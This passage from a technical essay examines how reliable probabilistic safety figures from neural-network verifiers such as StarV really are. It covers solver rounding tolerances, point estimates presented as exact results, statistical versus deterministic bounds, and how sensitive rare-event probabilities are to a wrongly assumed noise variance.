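| The truncated region has the stated mass | Closed formula if the variables are independent, otherwise an estimate | Rounding, or sampling error if the variables are correlated |
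| The stars cover every state reachable from that region | Theorem in exact arithmetic | Rounding, linear-programming tolerances |
| The branches overlap only with probability zero | Theorem in exact arithmetic | Rounding of a neuron input that is exactly zero |
| The mass of each star is correct | Estimate | Sampling error, bias on thin stars |
| The dropped mass is fully counted | Trivial if StarV drops nothing, otherwise an estimate | Underestimated or missing stars |

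No verifier can establish that a plant is linear or that its noise is Gaussian. Even perfect software could prove only that, if the model is right, the violation probability is at most p.

The coverage theorem concerns real numbers, but StarV uses linear-programming solvers that work in floating-point arithmetic. Tran and colleagues list two, Gurobi and GLPK. Such solvers allow small constraint violations, and Gurobi's default tolerance is one millionth.

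A small solver error does little harm when the verifier checks whether to split on a neuron. Suppose the neuron's input ranges from −0.0000001 to 5 and the solver returns 0 as the minimum. The verifier then skips the split and passes on a slightly negative number where ReLU would give zero. The resulting error is at most 0.0000001, because ReLU's two linear pieces meet at zero, and it stays small unless later weights are very large.

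Wrongly declaring a thin star empty is a worse solver error, because it drops the star's whole probability mass. A strip one millionth of a standard deviation wide can have a mass of 0.0000004, which is more than 100 times the smallest cruise-control probability in Tran's slides. Tolerances that are harmless for most purposes could therefore matter in that example.

The deployed controller also rounds its calculations, often to fewer digits than the verifier, so the network in the car computes a slightly different function from the one StarV analyzes.

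### What "exact" means

In the StarV papers, "exact" means that the analysis follows every branch. Tran and colleagues make a stronger claim when they write that this mode computes "the precise probability of safety violation". The computed probability is an estimate, and elsewhere in the same paper they write that StarV "precisely estimates" it.

The theorems show that the violation mass equals the sum of the masses of the unsafe parts of the stars. StarV estimates the terms of that sum, so its result is also an estimate. Tran states in slides that the probability of a temporal property can be "computed exactly or estimated". There too, "exactly" refers to the inclusion–exclusion formula, whose terms are all Gaussian integrals.

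In exact mode, StarV prints the same estimate as both the lower and upper bound. Readers can easily mistake this estimate for the known value, because that is what identical bounds mean in most verification work.

The violation mass can be computed without sampling in two cases. If no output star intersects the unsafe region, which linear programs can verify, the violation mass is zero. If every output star lies inside the unsafe region, the violation mass equals the input mass, which has a closed formula when the variables are independent. In all other cases, the result depends on estimated masses.

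### Goubault and Putot's "fully guaranteed" bounds

Goubault and Putot describe the results of their zonotope method as fully guaranteed. They call ProbStar a hybrid, with guaranteed sets but only estimated probabilities. Tran and colleagues, by contrast, place their own 2023 work among the methods with a "formal guarantee". They criticise sampling-based methods for giving no guarantee, although their 2023 work uses sampling for its integrals.

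Goubault and Putot are right about StarV and mostly right about their own method. Their method computes bounds by summing known weights, so the bounds have no sampling error.

The bounds leave out rounding errors. They also seem to apply to inputs that a sensor clips to the region, because of how the method treats the Gaussian tails. For an unbounded Gaussian, one has to add the tail mass, which raises the upper bound for property 2 with network 1-6 from 0.020 to about 0.033.

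That interval is guaranteed but wide. StarV's figure of nine in a million is far more informative if it is correct, but it has no error bar.

### Deterministic bounds, statistical bounds and point estimates

A deterministic bound holds with certainty if the model is right. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compute such bounds from provably safe and provably unsafe boxes, as Li and colleagues do, but halve the undecided boxes instead of fitting regression trees. They prove that both bounds are valid whenever the algorithm stops, but acknowledge that they don't account for floating-point errors.

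A statistical bound can fail, with a stated probability, because of an unlucky sample. NNV3's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the NNV tool's documentation, describes a method of this kind based on conformal inference. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on m random inputs and give each output a score, its largest scaled distance from a central point in any coordinate.
2. Sort the scores and choose one near the top, say the second largest.
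3. Draw the box that contains all outputs with that score or less.

With 100,000 samples and the second-largest score, the box contains a new random output with probability above 0.9999, with confidence above 0.9995. If the box lies in the safe region, the violation probability is below one in 10,000 at that confidence. The distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian, but the samples must come from the right one. A smaller bound requires more samples, and a bound of one in a billion at the same confidence would require about ten billion samples.

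For networks with very large outputs, NNV3 combines this method with stars. It trains a small ReLU network to imitate the original, computes the small network's star set, and enlarges that set by a conformal bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs.

Wang and Tsiotras also report statistical bounds. Their proof of soundness assumes correct branch probabilities, but in the experiments they estimate each one from N = 100,000 samples. Suppose the estimated lower bound on safety exceeds the required probability by a margin g. They calculate the confidence in the verdict as at least

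1 − exp(−N g² / (2V + 2g/3)),

where V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the branch probabilities p. If the estimate is 0.96 and the requirement is 0.95, thousands of small branches make V about 0.96 and the confidence 99.4%. With a single branch, V is about 0.04 and the chance of error is negligible.

This confidence is approximate. Wang and Tsiotras don't know the true p, so they use the estimates in V. The formula also assumes a single test, while the algorithm checks its bounds after every iteration and can stop at the first success. When the margins are large, neither problem should change many verdicts.

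A point estimate without an error bar has no such statement attached, and most of StarV's probabilities are of this kind.

| StarV output | Kind of result |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict | Deterministic, apart from solver tolerances |
| Input mass, independent variables | Closed formula, accurate to rounding |
| Violation mass in exact mode | Point estimate |
| Lower and upper bounds with filtering | Interval between two point estimates |
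| Probability of a temporal property | Point estimate, or interval between two |

The filtered intervals are the most likely to mislead readers because they look like deterministic bounds. The argument behind them is valid, but it relies on estimated numbers, and one published interval does not contain the known answer.

### Why upper bounds are enough

A safety claim has the form "the probability of a violation is at most p". To support it, a verifier needs only numbers that are certainly not too small:

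violation probability ≤ sum of upper bounds on the unsafe stars + upper bound on the dropped mass + tail mass.

The total doesn't include the masses of the safe stars, so errors in them don't affect it. The branches don't have to be disjoint either, because counting some probability twice only makes the total larger. An overestimate can't lead a verifier to certify a dangerous controller, though it can prevent certification of a safe one. But coverage becomes essential, because a missing star could contain a violation.

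Checking coverage rigorously is cheaper than it sounds. When a solver finds that the constraints Cα ≤ d have no solution, it can return a list of nonnegative multipliers y as evidence. Any α that satisfied the constraints would also satisfy yᵀCα ≤ yᵀd. If every predicate variable lies between −3 and 3, the left side is at least −3 times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of yᵀC. So if

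yᵀd < −3 ‖yᵀC‖₁,

the star is certainly empty. A program can check this inequality with exact fractions, without trusting the solver. The verifier would also have to track rounding in the centres and basis matrices, for example by storing each entry as a small interval.

### Three ways to bound the masses

Botev's upper bound needs no sampling but becomes loose with many variables. The verifier would solve one optimisation problem for each unsafe star, or 80,621 for property 2 on network 1-6. If a star has more constraints than variables, the verifier can try several independent subsets of the constraints and use the smallest bound. Botev's theorem that the relative error vanishes cannot replace this bound, because it concerns a limit far out in the tail and gives no error bar for a particular star.

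The verifier can also enclose each star in a box and compute the box's mass with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Finding the box takes two linear programs per variable, or about 806,000 for the same example, which would take 13 minutes at a millisecond each. If the variables are correlated, the verifier first rewrites them in terms of independent ones, as Boetius and colleagues do by adding a linear layer in front of the network.

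Boxes fit badly around pointed shapes. A triangle with two sides along the axes fills half of its box, but the five-dimensional equivalent fills only 1/120. If every unsafe star were a small shape of this kind, the bound for property 2 would be about 0.0011 instead of 0.000009, which is still less than a tenth of the rival methods' upper bounds. With the 54 variables of a 50-step control loop, the box would have about 2 × 10^71 times the volume of the shape, and the boxes would be useless.

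The remaining option is a single confidence interval for the whole sum. Suppose the weights drawn for star i never exceed cᵢ, and the verifier makes nᵢ independent draws. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true sum is at most

estimated sum + √(½ ln(1/δ) Σ cᵢ²/nᵢ)

with confidence 1 − δ. For 80,621 stars of equal mass whose weights never exceed twice that mass, one draw per star gives a bound 1.5% above the estimate at 99.99% confidence. If the weights can reach 100 times the mass, 100 draws per star give 7.6%. Computing a separate interval for every star and adding the upper ends would be wasteful. In the easier case, it would take about 180,000 draws per star to get the same 1.5%.

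| Method | Work per unsafe star | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botev's upper bound | One optimisation problem | Deterministic | Loose with many variables |
| Enclosing box | Two linear programs per variable | Deterministic | Very loose beyond a few variables |
| Combined confidence interval | A limit on the weights, then a few draws | Statistical | Needs valid limits cᵢ and independent draws |

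The combined interval looks like the best choice for StarV, because it makes use of the large number of stars and would change the existing procedure least. The limits cᵢ can come from Botev's bound, but the draws would have to be independent, which Botev's usual quasi-random points are not.

A verifier could also use disjoint boxes from the start instead of stars. Boetius and colleagues solved a set of ACAS Xu robustness problems this way in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier verifier. But the method solves fewer problems as the number of inputs grows. When Wang and Tsiotras ran it with a two-minute limit, it solved 92% of the five-input ACAS Xu problems, 42% of a set with 30 inputs, and 19% of a set with 784. A control loop with dozens of disturbances and a requirement far stricter than the 95% in those tests would presumably be harder.

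### If the variance is wrong

Rigorous integration doesn't help if the Gaussian is wrong. For example, a single untruncated disturbance α has mean 0 and causes a violation when it exceeds a threshold. The engineer assumes its standard deviation is 1, but the true value is 1.1.

| Threshold | Assumed probability | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.00319 | 2.4 |
| 4.5 | 0.0000034 | 0.0000215 | 6.3 |
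| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

Errors in the variance matter more for rarer events. At a threshold of 6 standard deviations, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the probability by 44%. Measuring a standard deviation to within 1% takes about 5,000 independent observations, so for very rare events the noise data will often limit the accuracy long before the integration does.

The shape of the distribution can matter even more. Suppose a sensor's errors are zero-mean Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of readings and 3 for the other 1%. The overall standard deviation is only 1.04, but the probability of an error above 6 is 0.00023, about 230,000 times the probability for a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1.

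Truncation doesn't protect against errors in the assumed Gaussian, because the tail mass is computed from that same Gaussian. With bounds at ±3 and a true standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the tail mass of one variable is 0.0064 instead of 0.0027. Over 50 steps with one disturbance each, the total tail mass is 0.27 instead of 0.126. An upper bound that includes the assumed tail mass may then be too low.

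Goubault and Putot's method handles uncertainty about the distribution directly. With ProbStars, changing μ or Σ doesn't change the stars if the input bounds stay the same, so StarV could keep the result of the slow splitting step and recompute only the masses for several plausible variances. These should include variances both smaller and larger than the assumed one, because a star close to the mean loses mass when the variance grows.

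Between −3 and 3, a Gaussian density with a standard deviation from 0.9 to 1.1 is at most 1.985 times the standard normal density. For five independent inputs, the factor is 1.985⁵, or about 31. If StarV's estimate of nine in a million for network 1-6 is right, the violation mass within those limits therefore stays below 0.00028 even if all five standard deviations are wrong by up to 10%. The tail mass, where at least one input falls outside the limits, could rise from 0.0134 to 0.0315.
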